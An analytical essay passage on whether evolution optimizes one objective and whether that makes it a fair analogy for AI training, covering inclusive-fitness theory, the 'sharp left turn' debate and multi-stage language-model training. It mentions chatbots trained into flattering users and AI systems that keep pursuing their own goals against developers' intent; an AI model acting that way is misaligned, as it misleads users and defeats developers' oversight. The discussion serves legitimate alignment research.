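Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte also discussed the sickle-cell problem, and Grafen has raised such cases himself, conceding that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links". The link about differing individuals holds just as well in a rock–paper–scissors cycle, so we cannot infer from it how often selection accumulates improvements. Birch allows that the links may have a different use, as a test that any good definition of individual fitness should pass.

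In 2006 Grafen extended the links to social behaviour by making inclusive fitness the maximand. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, point out that this version requires the effects of different individuals' behaviour simply to add up. They illustrate the difficulty with a model of self-sacrifice. Suppose an animal sacrifices itself with probability z, its neighbours do so with probability y, and its expected number of offspring is proportional to

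(1 − z)(1 + ay)

where a is the benefit of having an altruistic neighbour. If mutations have small effects, evolution stops where the following function is at its maximum:

r ln(1 + az) + ln(1 − z)

With a relatedness r of 1/2 and a benefit a of 4, the maximum is at z = 1/6. We could therefore describe these animals as maximizing this function, but it is neither the number of offspring nor inclusive fitness, and Lehmann and Rousset see no clear biological meaning in its parts. They consider the description formally correct but not very informative.

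### The search for a goal function

Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, asked whether any reasonably simple goal could describe how individuals behave once evolution has reached an equilibrium. Their model has infinitely many islands, each with N adults, who interact once or repeatedly and reproduce asexually. Some offspring migrate to other islands, and all offspring compete for the places of adults that die. Each individual inherits its strategy from its parent. The model is a favourable test of the idea that individuals act as maximizers, because it has no genetic obstacles of the sickle-cell kind.

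A strategy is uninvadable if any mutant strategy is certain to die out. To find such strategies, Lehmann and colleagues follow the descendants of one mutant on its island until none are left there, and calculate their average fitness:

W = Σ pₖwₖ

Here wₖ is a mutant's expected number of surviving descendants, on any island, after one round of reproduction when k of the N adults on its island belong to its lineage. The probability that a randomly chosen member of the lineage lives on such an island is pₖ. A strategy is uninvadable if and only if no mutant has a higher W than the residents.

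Evolution therefore maximizes W in this model, but W describes how a lineage fares over many generations. An individual's goal would have to rank the outcomes of its own behaviour, given what everyone else is doing now. The question is whether some such goal has Nash equilibria that are exactly the uninvadable strategies.

An obvious candidate is one's own fitness plus the fitness of one's neighbours, weighted by relatedness. The siblings from the discussion of Hamilton's rule show how it can fail. Helping costs 2 offspring and gives a full sibling 3. Suppose two siblings who help each other also gain a bonus of 1.2 each. If nobody helps, an individual with this goal would not start helping, because it would lose 2 and count its sibling's gain as only 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. But a rare allele for helping would spread. Half of the helpers' siblings also help, so helpers gain 2.2 half of the time and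 lose 2 the other half, which averages +0.1. The goal fails because the weighted sum treats the sibling's behaviour as fixed, but a sibling with the same allele would also help.

Lehmann and colleagues found mismatches in both directions on islands with two adults. They let an individual's fecundity be proportional to

1 + αx − βxy − γx²

where x is its own effort and y is its neighbour's. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 0.01, and little migration, the uninvadable effort is not a Nash equilibrium for individuals that maximize the weighted sum. With α = 1, β = −1 and γ = 0.5, again with little migration, there is a Nash equilibrium that mutants can invade.

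A better candidate is that individuals maximize their own expected fitness, assuming that some neighbours will copy whatever they do, with probabilities that match how often neighbours on an island share recent ancestry. In the sibling example, this gives the correct +0.1. This candidate can still fail when a strategy changes those probabilities, for instance by helping more of a lineage's members survive side by side. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that "no simple and general individual-centered goal function emerges".

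There are exceptions. If all offspring migrate, neighbours are unrelated, so individuals behave as if maximizing their own fitness in any game. The copying goal also works for siblings who interact before they disperse, because their relatedness does not depend on how they behave.

### Own payoff, group interest and rivalry

Lehmann and colleagues did find a goal that works for every kind of interaction when selection is weak, meaning that the interaction has only a small effect on survival or fecundity. It does not cover traits that affect migration. With two adults per island, an individual behaves as if maximizing the sum of

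- (1 − λ)(1 − r) × its own payoff
- (1 − λ)r × the payoff each would get if both did what it does
- λ(1 − r) × its own payoff minus its neighbour's

where payoffs measure the effect of the interaction on fecundity. The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far neighbours compete with each other for places to breed. Lehmann and colleagues call the three parts self-interest, group interest and rivalry.

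Both r and λ depend on migration. If one adult on each island dies at a time and a fraction m of offspring migrate, r is (1 − m)/(1 + m) and λ is (1 − m)²/[2 − (1 − m)²]. The table gives the resulting weights as shares of their total.

| Offspring that migrate | Own payoff | Group interest | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 13% | 59% | 28% |

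When few offspring migrate, neighbours are usually close relatives, but they are also each other's main competitors. At 10 per cent migration their relatedness is 0.82. An act that costs 2 units of fecundity and gives a neighbour 3 appears to satisfy Hamilton's rule, since 0.82 × 3 is about 2.5. But the neighbour's extra offspring mostly compete for places on the same island. If the neighbour does not help in return, the weighted total is 0.13 × (−2) + 0.59 × 1 + 0.28 × (−5), or about −1.1, so selection opposes the act. It would favour helping only if the neighbour gained more than about 6.4. (Hamilton's rule gives the same answer if b and c count offspring that actually find a place to breed.)

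The group-interest part resembles a moral principle, because it depends on what would happen if everyone did the same. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, had reached a similar result by letting preferences themselves evolve. When individuals cannot observe one another's preferences, a mixture of selfishness and this kind of morality is evolutionarily stable. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann later added a concern for other members of the group, which arises from limited group resources and the risk of conflict with other groups.

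This is probably the best case for saying that evolution gives individuals a goal, but the goal still varies with the population. The same species would evolve different weights at different rates of migration, so even if evolution shaped individuals to maximize this function, we can't infer their priorities without knowing how they lived.

### Inclusive fitness as an approximation

Levin and Grafen (2021) defend inclusive fitness in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*. They object that the weighted sum Lehmann and colleagues tested double-counts help and is not Hamilton's inclusive fitness. They instead count only what the individual causes, measured against what residents normally do. They also assume that organisms can mix strategies, for example by helping on 1 per cent of occasions. With both changes, they find that individuals at equilibrium do maximize inclusive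 fitness.

In the sibling example, the assumption about mixing does all the work. If the sibling never helps, the corrected formula still gives −2 + 1/2 × 3 = −0.5 for helping. Now suppose a mutant helps on a fraction p of occasions in a population that never does. Averaged over siblings with and without the mutation, its payoff is

½(p + 1.2p²) − ½(2p) = −0.5p + 0.6p²

The payoff is negative for small p, as inclusive fitness predicts, because mutants rarely earn the bonus, but it becomes positive once p exceeds 5/6. A mutant that nearly always helps can therefore invade a population that is optimal by the measure of inclusive fitness. Levin and Grafen's proof uses first and second derivatives, which test only small departures from what residents do. They expect small departures to be the norm near equilibrium, since most behaviour is conditional and opportunities to behave differently come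 up by chance. This expectation is reasonable but does not rule out exceptions.

Their 2019 paper makes a more practical case for inclusive fitness. Neighbour-modulated fitness predicts gene frequencies correctly in more models, but it includes help from others, which an animal cannot control, so it poorly describes what the animal seems designed to do. It is also hard to use in the field. If few birds ever get a chance to help, and those that do help lose two offspring, an observer would see helpers raising fewer young than other birds even while the allele for helping spreads. The allele spreads because many of its carriers received help and never had a chance to give any, but including those carriers in the average would require knowing their genes. An observer who uses inclusive fitness needs only the cost, the benefit and the relatedness.

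Levin and Grafen accept that inclusive fitness isn't well defined when fitness effects are not additive. They argue that it is still a close enough approximation to guide research and that critics have offered no usable replacement. That is a good reason for biologists to keep using it, but a weaker reason to treat it as evolution's objective, because an approximation can be useful for studying birds and wasps and still omit something that matters elsewhere.

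Birch suggests giving up the search for a universal principle and looking for conditional ones. Theorists would work out which mating systems, mutation rates and forms of social life lead selection to maximize a given measure. Biologists who found a trait close to its optimum could then infer that such conditions probably held in its past, and test the inference. The rarity of the conditions would no longer count against the idea, since it would make each well-optimized trait more informative about its history. In Birch's view, biologists can use optimality models to generate hypotheses without a universal principle, and need one only if they want to assume in advance that the optimum evolved.

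### Unity of purpose

Searching for an individual's goal also assumes that the individual has only one. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha argues that biologists may treat an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its evolved traits all contribute to the same overall goal. A wolf's teeth, stomach and hunting behaviour fit together in this way. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* distinguishes between fitness as a measure of how populations change and fitness as a goal that explains how an organism's parts form a working whole.

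Levin and Grafen attribute the success of individual-level thinking partly to the fact that most genes in a body benefit from the same things and tend to suppress those that don't. Where genes benefit from different outcomes, the organism lacks unity of purpose for the traits affected. In the earlier example of a fetus that can draw extra food from its mother, selection on its maternal genes favours two portions and selection on its paternal genes favours four. Biologists can reasonably treat that fetus as a single agent when studying how it builds a heart, but not when studying how much food it takes from its mother.

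## The dispute over evolution as a model of AI training, from 2019

An approximate objective may be good enough for studying birds and wasps, but people in the debate about AI use evolution's objective to judge how far human motives have strayed from it. If that objective is vague, their judgment may be misleading. How much this matters depends on the version of the argument, and the argument has become more ambitious since 2019.

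### From illustration to evidence

Hubinger and colleagues used evolution to explain some new terms. They call training a base optimizer because it searches through possible programs for one that scores well. If the program it finds also searches for options that score well by some objective of its own, they call that program a mesa-optimizer. In their comparison, evolution corresponds to training and the human brain to the mesa-optimizer. Plants only carry out habits that selection has favoured, but humans pursue goals, which lead them to do things without evolutionary precedent, such as building computers. Deciding not to have children is a "possible example" of how such behaviour can score badly by evolution's objective. Hubinger and colleagues offered the comparison as "an evocative analogy" and only to some extent as proof that such a mismatch can occur.

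By 2022, Yudkowsky was using the comparison as evidence. In a list published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he calls human evolution "our one data point" on what happens when an outer process produces general intelligence. On his account, human behaviour still served fitness after people took up farming and diverged from it only much later, when contraception and many other technologies arrived in a short period. Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect a similar divergence in AI. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training penalizes. But if a goal produces the right behaviour in every training case, training never corrects it, however badly it would work elsewhere. He therefore expects skills to carry over to new conditions better than the intended goals do.

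Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), calls the moment this happens a "sharp left turn". Apes could not reason about fitness, so they ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. Humans can reason about fitness, but they invented condoms and went on enjoying food for its own sake. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts without any idea of winter. Selection could produce that instinct far more easily than a brain that plans ahead. The supplement suggests that training has similarly given chatbots an impulse to flatter their users, although developers wanted them to be helpful.

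These works describe evolution's objective in different words:

| Work | What evolution optimized for |
|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | "inclusive genetic fitness", then "their alleles' frequency in the population" |
| Yudkowsky for MIRI, 2022 | "inclusive reproductive fitness", "inclusive genetic fitness" and "relative inclusive reproductive fitness" |
| Soares, 2022 | "inclusive genetic fitness" |
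| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, online supplement, 2025 | "the goal of passing on our genes" |

The phrases refer to more than one quantity. Inclusive fitness is a property of an individual, while frequency is a property of an allele. An allele's frequency can rise as its carriers' inclusive fitness falls, which happens when a driver spreads. Yudkowsky uses three names for the objective, though he says evolution optimized our ancestors for "this one thing and nothing else".

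The economist Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) summarizes the book's argument without naming any objective. In Hanson's paraphrase, even if you know that selection or training produced a mind, you know little about what it will want outside the conditions that shaped it. For example, nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream or that peacocks would like enormous tails. If this is the real argument, it hardly depends on whether evolution had one objective or many.

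### Moths, breeders and Go

In 2023 the writer Kaj Sotala objected that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not the goal of selection. Sotala's example was the peppered moth. Most peppered moths in England were pale, which hid them from birds, until factories blackened the cities and dark moths became common there. When the air grew cleaner, pale moths took over again. On this view, selection favoured paleness, then darkness, then paleness again, with no constant target behind the changes.

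To show what the fitness figures measure, Sotala imagines a breeder who selects moths for paleness. The breeder starts with 36 pale moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones, and lets all of the pale moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones breed. The frequency of the pale allele then rises from 60 per cent to 67.5 per cent. If every chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each copy of the pale allele leaves 45 copies and each copy of the dark allele leaves 32.5. These numbers are the alleles' fitnesses, but the breeder wanted pale moths and wasn't thinking about fitness. The equations stay the same if birds do the choosing instead. Sotala concludes that natural selection did not optimize moths for fitness either, and that it shaped humans to want many separate things that most people still want, such as sex, food and the survival of their children.

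The AI researcher Leo Gao accepted most of the biology but rejected the comparison between a breeder and the birds that eat moths. A breeder picks a colour and then arranges for moths of that colour to reproduce. In nature, the environment determines which colour is favoured, and moths darken because dark ones survive better on dark trees. Since the favoured colour is not arbitrary, he argued, survival and reproduction are closer to selection's target than any colour is.

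Gao seems right about this, since foreseeing the dark moths required knowing why selection had favoured pale ones, not just that it had. But Sotala's list of traits is the better guide to how animals will behave in a new environment, because they bring their existing drives with them. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, makes a similar point with cows. We say that farmers breed cows for milk, although we could say that they breed them for fitness. If we described nature the same way, we would say that it selected humans to hunt, gather, mate, find allies and avoid disease, and human motives would then look much closer to what selection favoured.

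Gao also doubted that shifting pressures set evolution apart from AI. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a numerical reward, and when several programs train against one another, what earns the reward keeps changing. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go, might at first win with a trick that fools weak opponents, then gain nothing from it once they learn to defend against it. Sotala replied that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, whereas selection favours bacteria that make a toxin at one time and bacteria that don't at another, as if AlphaGo were rewarded for losing once it had learned to win.

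This reply goes too far, since bacteria succeed in both periods by outgrowing their rivals, and only how they do so has changed. But Gao's comparison doesn't show that evolution has a single objective. No fixed score can rank strategies that beat one another in a cycle, whether bacteria or programs use them, so the comparison shows that some kinds of AI training also lack a single objective.

### The weak argument and the strong one

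During this exchange, Sotala distinguished two arguments that people often conflate. The weak argument is that a behaviour spreads because of some effect it has, and animals keep performing it after a change of context removes that effect, so an AI trained to do something useful in one setting may do something else in another. The strong argument is that humans now behave in ways completely unrelated to what evolution selected them for, so we should expect a trained AI to depart from its intended goal beyond recognition.

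The weak argument does not depend on natural selection having a single objective. Suppose that animals of some species always eat the sweeter of two foods. In their old habitat, the sweeter food was also the more nourishing one nine times out of ten, but in a new habitat it is more nourishing only twice out of ten. The animals still follow the same rule, but it no longer has the effect that made it spread. To see this, we need to know only how choosing sweeter food used to help the animals, not whether selection was ultimately maximizing offspring, inclusive fitness or nothing at all.

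The strong argument is about how far humans fall short of what evolution optimized for, so it needs a standard to measure them against. If selection favoured different things at different times, we would expect humans to have a jumble of desires even if nothing had gone wrong. Sotala therefore thinks that the strong argument requires evolution to have optimized consistently for one coherent thing. A weaker premise might be enough. If people fell far short by every plausible standard, it would not matter which one evolution had optimized for.

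Gao thinks the weak argument is the only one needed, even for a sharp left turn. Some drives, such as the drive to blink, almost completely specify the behaviour they produce. Others, such as curiosity or the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do, and what they do can change suddenly when circumstances change. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease. Then people eradicated smallpox, in very little time by evolutionary standards and without any new drive. Sotala replied that ancient people would have easily understood the motive and might have welcomed the achievement. If an AI's goals carried over to new situations that faithfully, we would probably be pleased. The example supports Gao's claim that old drives can produce radically new behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour will usually be unwelcome.

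Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar distinction in the discussion under *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). Nearly everyone agrees that a model trained on some reward will not necessarily want that reward, and human evolution is a fair example. People disagree about how likely a catastrophic mismatch is if developers take no special precautions. Byrnes declines to give a single probability for all learning algorithms. He guesses about 50 per cent for the kind that seems most likely to produce very capable AI, and does not base this estimate on evolution.

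### Differences in mechanism

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argued that evolution is poor evidence about AI, whatever its objective may have been. Genes build a brain that learns for a lifetime, but death erases what it learned, and selection makes only one small adjustment to the gene pool each generation. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years. Culture let people pass some of this learning on. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The sudden rise in human abilities would then come from removing an enormous bottleneck. AI developers don't have a similar bottleneck, because they do not discard billions of steps of learning after every small adjustment.

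Pope makes a related objection about values. Every brain starts learning afresh from the rewards and surprises of its own surroundings, so a prehistoric forager and a modern office worker are more like two models trained separately on different data. The usual account treats them as a single model that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. On Pope's view, comparing the two can't show how a single model would behave after such a move.

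This is a good objection for learned values, but it is weaker for the parts of the brain that determine what is rewarding in the first place. Selection shaped the taste for sugar when people seldom found much of it, and people still have that taste now that supermarkets sell plenty.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge large differences. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the book's online supplement, explains that selection is limited to what fits in a genome of about 750 megabytes, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a model directly. They do not find this reassuring, because they think genes had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so the simplest way to make people look honest was sometimes to make them honest. A large model has plenty of room for such a guide. Their account of how honesty evolved is speculative, but it shows that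 a difference between evolution and AI training need not make AI safer. Rejecting the comparison with evolution also means that human kindness can't be cited as a reason to expect safe AI.

### Humans as a success story

Jacob Cannell drew the opposite conclusion from the analogy in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Cannell estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species, measured by copies of the genes that define each species. Cannell also argues that if intelligence tended to make species lose interest in reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of intelligent species that died out this way, and they have found none. This second argument is weak because, as Cannell partly concedes, a species that had died out this way would not be around to notice, and no other species is known to have developed advanced technology.

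Critics objected that Cannell was counting the wrong thing. Selection favours alleles that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the total number of copies. Suppose that ten people have two children each and, for simplicity, that each child counts as one copy of its parent's allele. One parent's allele then makes up 2 of 20 copies. If that parent had an extra child, it would make up 3 of 21, or one-seventh. If the parent instead prevented six of the other births, it would make up 2 of 14, which is also one-seventh. Both plans increase the allele's share equally, but only the extra child increases the total.

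A commenter who disputed the critics' measure pointed out that, by this standard, an allele that reduced a population from a million to ten would be a complete success as long as all ten survivors carried it. This is true, and it seems absurd only if we expect selection to preserve the species. The harmful male allele and the driver both spread while lowering everyone's reproduction, so the critics are right about what selection tracks. Cannell considers the choice of measure a quibble because humans are plainly not extinct, but a claim that evolution succeeded depends on the measure as much as a claim that it failed.

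Byrnes also argued that evolution's history fits many different objectives, so it doesn't show which one evolution was optimizing. Evolution so far would look the same whether it had been optimizing for copies of genes in physical DNA, for copies that include accurate computer simulations, or for anything that does the same job as DNA. If people one day moved their minds onto computers, they would score zero on the first objective and perhaps very highly on the others.

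*Have we really forsaken natural selection?* also argues that humans are well aligned with natural selection, understood broadly. One reader replied that this is a reason to expect AI systems to become good at surviving, but no reason to expect them to do what their developers tried to train them to do. The same objection is the main weakness of Cannell's case, because a developer would not be satisfied with a system that became very numerous but didn't do what the developer asked for.

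Soares had answered a milder version of the case in 2022, when people pointed out that humans do love their children. He replied that most parents would still love a child whose mind had moved to silicon and no longer had a genome. Parents' love and their genetic success usually go together, but new technology can separate them. Soares also notes that clever people are often eager to have more accurate beliefs but not to replace their enjoyment of meals with calculations about genetic fitness.

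### Breeding as a closer comparison

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that natural selection is a fairly weak analogy for training and that animal breeding is a better one, because developers shape training on purpose. If people carefully bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he would expect it to work across the present range of human behaviour, and perhaps to fail only at abilities far beyond it. A 2026 essay develops the idea using dogs. Breeders chose the surroundings in which dogs had to succeed, much as developers choose a model's training data, and over about ten thousand years they produced animals that are calmer than wolves and respond hormonally to human faces. The essay does not claim that a superintelligent dog would be safe, since it might decide to replace its owners with better ones.

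Breeding removes the doubt about the objective, because a breeder can say what the target was. We can then check whether the animals match it, and sometimes they don't. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* gives the example of hens that breeders selected for laying the most eggs in a shared coop. These hens turned out to be bullies that made their neighbours less productive. They support the weak argument better than contraception does, because the target was explicit and the result still surprised people. But Muir fixed the problem by judging whole cages instead of single birds, which counts against the idea that a bad outcome is inevitable.

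In a dialogue, a member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, used tigers to defend the pessimistic view. Tigers look vividly orange to humans, but their prey can barely tell orange from green, so selection for concealment put no pressure on the colour to change. Selection controls the features it tests, and other features may turn out almost any way. Dog breeders started from an animal they knew well and still produced pugs that struggle to breathe, and AI developers would be starting from something much stranger. The optimist in the dialogue answers that training can test far more than a breeder can, because it gives feedback on billions of examples. Finding out how far that feedback amounts to one objective requires studying training rather than animals.

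### Trying each objective in turn

We can now test the original argument with each candidate for evolution's objective, starting with the simplest, the number of offspring. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any, so most people do want them. Limiting family size is also not new. In one study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. But parents who cannot feed or carry another child may raise more survivors by having fewer, like the birds that lay a moderate number of eggs, so limiting family size doesn't by itself show that people have stopped behaving in ways that spread their genes.

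Sperm banks are a harder case. A man could easily use them to father a hundred or more children, but very few men try. Byrnes observes that even people who know what inclusive genetic fitness is, and know that donating would raise it, often don't donate. Sotala explains that sperm banks didn't exist when human drives evolved. That is surely correct, but it repeats the weak argument and explains the shortfall without removing it. If the objective is offspring, people want something related to it and don't pursue the objective itself.

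Inclusive fitness gives much the same answer, since a sperm donor's children count towards it too. If someone could either have one more child or help a full sister raise three more, Hamilton's rule favours helping the sister, because three children multiplied by her relatedness of one half is more than one. Many people help their relatives generously, but hardly anyone would decide by this calculation. Using inclusive fitness as the objective does change which behaviour looks like a departure from it. Kindness to strangers lowers a person's inclusive fitness in a modern city, but the same disposition could have raised it in a small group where most neighbours were kin.

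The objective could instead be copies of a single allele. Most alleles are inherited fairly, so the best way for a person to spread one is to have more surviving children, and the result is the same as before. For a driver, or for the paternal copy of an imprinted gene, the best strategy would be different, and nobody pursues that either. But selection may have had no way to produce such a goal. Until recently no one had heard of DNA, and a critic writing in 2026 argues that a genome could not reliably specify such an abstract wish in every environment. If so, the goal's absence in people is weak evidence about whether training could produce a goal that developers can describe.

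The same critic objects that selection acts on traits, not molecules. An animal could easily carry several extra copies of its genome in every cell without becoming any fitter. This refutes the idea that people ought to want as much of their DNA in the world as possible. The objection goes too far as a general rule, because jumping genes do spread by copying themselves if the copies get into eggs or sperm. But if selection does act on traits, people who want a future full of people like themselves are fairly close to what it favoured, and the parents in Soares's example may not have abandoned that even when they accept a child made of silicon.

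The conclusion changes most if success is measured by cultural spread. Teachers, missionaries and campaigners work hard to pass on what they believe, sometimes forgoing children to do so. By this standard, a childless priest with many converts is a success. Contraception, the favourite example of human misalignment, becomes an example of alignment, because the habit of using it has spread around the world. Still, people spread customs because they think them true, useful or enjoyable. Few would switch to a religion merely because it was gaining followers faster than their own, so people are not maximizing cultural spread either.

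Under every candidate, then, people fail to adopt the outer criterion as their goal, so the weak argument holds. The size of the gap depends on the measure. A man with two children who could have had two hundred has reached 1 per cent of his potential, while by Cannell's count his species has outdone other apes ten-thousandfold. Calling the divergence drastic requires choosing which of these numbers is relevant, and evolution provides no basis for that choice.

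Soares accepts that natural selection isn't coherent enough to want anything, but doesn't find this reassuring, because human wishes aren't very coherent either. An AI system with its own goals might correctly conclude that its developers had never wanted any one thing in particular, and keep pursuing those goals anyway.

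## Whether AI training has a single objective

AI training may not have a single objective, although people who compare it with evolution usually assume it does. A single step of gradient descent has one objective, because it lowers one number, but developers train a chatbot in several stages, with a different loss in each. They also sometimes train programs against one another, and then there may be no common number to lower.

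### Selection as a gradient step

One step of selection can look much like one step of training. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both as

Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

θ̄ is the average traits of a population in biology and the parameters of a network in AI. The slope f measures how much performance improves with a small change in each trait or parameter, and M determines how far a given slope moves it. The term b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

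When selection acts on one trait, M is the trait's variance. If body length has a variance of 4 and each extra unit of length raises relative fitness by 0.05, selection increases average length by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. In gradient descent, M is the step size the programmer chooses, so a step size of 0.1 and a slope of 2 also give a change of 0.2. Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent that adds momentum and a separate step size for each parameter, also fits the formula.

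Frank derives the formula from the Price equation and says that it is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It therefore holds whether or not a process has a lasting objective. Programmers start with a performance function and use it to calculate the next parameters, whereas biologists who use the Price equation calculate fitness afterwards, from the change in frequencies. Selection has a slope at every step, but the formula does not require the slopes at different steps to come from the same function.

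Under stricter assumptions, selection does follow the gradient of a fixed function. For example, suppose a lineage is a point on a map where fitness rises towards the east. Mutants are equally likely to appear one step north, south, east or west. A northern or southern mutant replaces its parent 50 per cent of the time, an eastern one 51 per cent and a western one 49 per cent. The northward and southward moves cancel out, so the average replacement moves the lineage 0.01 steps east. As mutations become smaller, the direction of the average move gets closer to that of the gradient.

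This result requires a fitness function that never changes, traits that vary continuously, mutations with no preferred direction, and no mixing of genes between lineages. Another version allows sex and large populations, but only if every mutation either spreads to the whole population or disappears. Even then, the randomness differs from that in training, which comes from calculating the gradient on a small sample of the data. The most doubtful condition is the unchanging fitness function. When plants compete for light, each change in average height alters which height is best, so the match with gradient descent holds for one step at a time.

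Frank also considers learning at two levels, which is closer to the human case. In Frank's simplified version of a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, each individual inherits a string of 20 binary digits, and only one of the million or so possible strings is beneficial. Selection alone will almost never find it. But if individuals can change digits at random during their lives, those born with strings closer to the target are more likely to find it. Selection then favours closer strings, even though offspring inherit only the digits their parents were born with. Some AI methods also discard the changes made in an inner round of training, using the result only to adjust the starting parameters. Ordinary training keeps its changes, which was part of Pope's objection to the analogy.

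### The stages of a language model's training

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes four stages in training current language models.

| Stage | What training favours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Giving a high probability to the actual next token of a text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitating good answers to instructions |
| Preference tuning | Answers of the kind that people preferred when shown two |
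| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Answers that pass a program's test, such as code that works |

In pretraining, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. This produces a model that continues a text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers add later training stages.

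Developers differ in which training objectives they use and how they combine them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers used only checkable rewards in reinforcement learning, because errors in a learned model of people's preferences could have dominated the training. They also ran reinforcement learning twice, to make one model that answers directly and another that reasons at length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own rewards. The company then trained one model to match the outputs of more than ten specialists by minimizing a weighted sum of its differences from them. This replaced an earlier stage of reinforcement learning on mixed rewards, which the report says often makes performance worse.

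Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model scores one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that training can combine these scores into a single reward, but then depends heavily on the judge's quality. DeepSeek uses the model in training as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. The standard can then change as the model changes, even within one stage of training.

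Some developers also write down principles. The AI company Anthropic says that it trained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, to behave in line with the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays "a crucial role" in training. But because principles in prose are not a loss function, they can affect gradient descent only through something that produces a number, such as examples to imitate or a judge's scores.

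### Adding rewards together

Within a stage, developers often want several things at once, such as correct, helpful and safe answers. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that in general no model can be the best possible on every reward, and that the usual workaround is a weighted sum. Many developers also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model, typically the one they started with, as *DéjàQ* (2026) does with a single checkable reward. With both features, training tries to maximize the average of

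Σ wₖRₖ(q, o) − β × D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here Rₖ(q, o) is the score on reward k for giving answer o to question q, and wₖ is that reward's weight. D measures how much the model's probabilities, π, differ from the reference model's, π_ref. It is zero when they are identical, and β sets how large the penalty is for a given difference.

Suppose a thorough answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.2 for brevity, while a terse one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity 0.3, the thorough answer scores higher overall, 1.06 to 0.97. If brevity has a weight of 0.5 instead, the terse answer scores higher, 1.15 to 1.10. The best model also depends on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the best model under the first set of weights gives the thorough answer only 71 per cent of the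 time, because moving further from the reference would add more penalty than reward.

With the weights fixed, this is a single objective with trade-offs, like the haulage firm's, though different weights would have made it a different objective. The firm could look up the prices of fuel and labour, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that developers have to tune the weights by hand.

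A common method called GRPO turns these totals into a training signal by comparing answers to the same question. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the formula, which subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, with a score of 1 against 0 for the rest, its signal is 1.73. If three in four are correct, each gets only 0.58. This is a little like frequency dependence, since a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. But a correct answer never gets a lower signal than a wrong one, however common it is, whereas hawks can do worse than doves when hawks are common.

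*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports an experiment with conflicting rewards. Its language agents work continuously instead of taking turns with a user, so the developers wanted them to say less. But questions that require linking several facts need longer answers. The developers first tried preference tuning on pairs of answers in which the quieter one was preferable. This improved the behaviour it favoured, but performance at linking facts fell by nearly a third. Reinforcement learning on the same starting model, with a reward that depended on the type of question, improved all four measures.

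The comparison changed both the training method and the reward, so it can't show how much each contributed. The explanation is plausible, though. The shorter of two correct answers is usually less thorough, and developers can't use a pair of answers to specify an exception for certain questions. At least part of the conflict therefore came from how the developers expressed their aim, rather than from an unavoidable trade-off.

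Other methods change the update itself. *GTA* (2025) combines imitation with reinforcement learning and checks whether their gradients point in opposing directions. If they do, it follows only the reward gradient. If the steps are small enough, each of these updates lowers the reward loss but may raise the imitation loss. This rule gives the reward priority when the two objectives conflict, without assigning them fixed relative weights.

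### Why the order of training matters

Even if every stage of training has a single objective, the finished model may not minimize any of them. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ. Developers first train it on the loss (θ − 1)² until it reaches the minimum, at θ = 1. They then take five gradient descent steps, with a learning rate of 0.1, on a second loss, (θ + 1)², which is lowest at θ = −1. Each step reduces the distance from −1 by a fifth, so θ goes from 1 to 0.6, 0.28, 0.02, −0.18 and finally −0.34.

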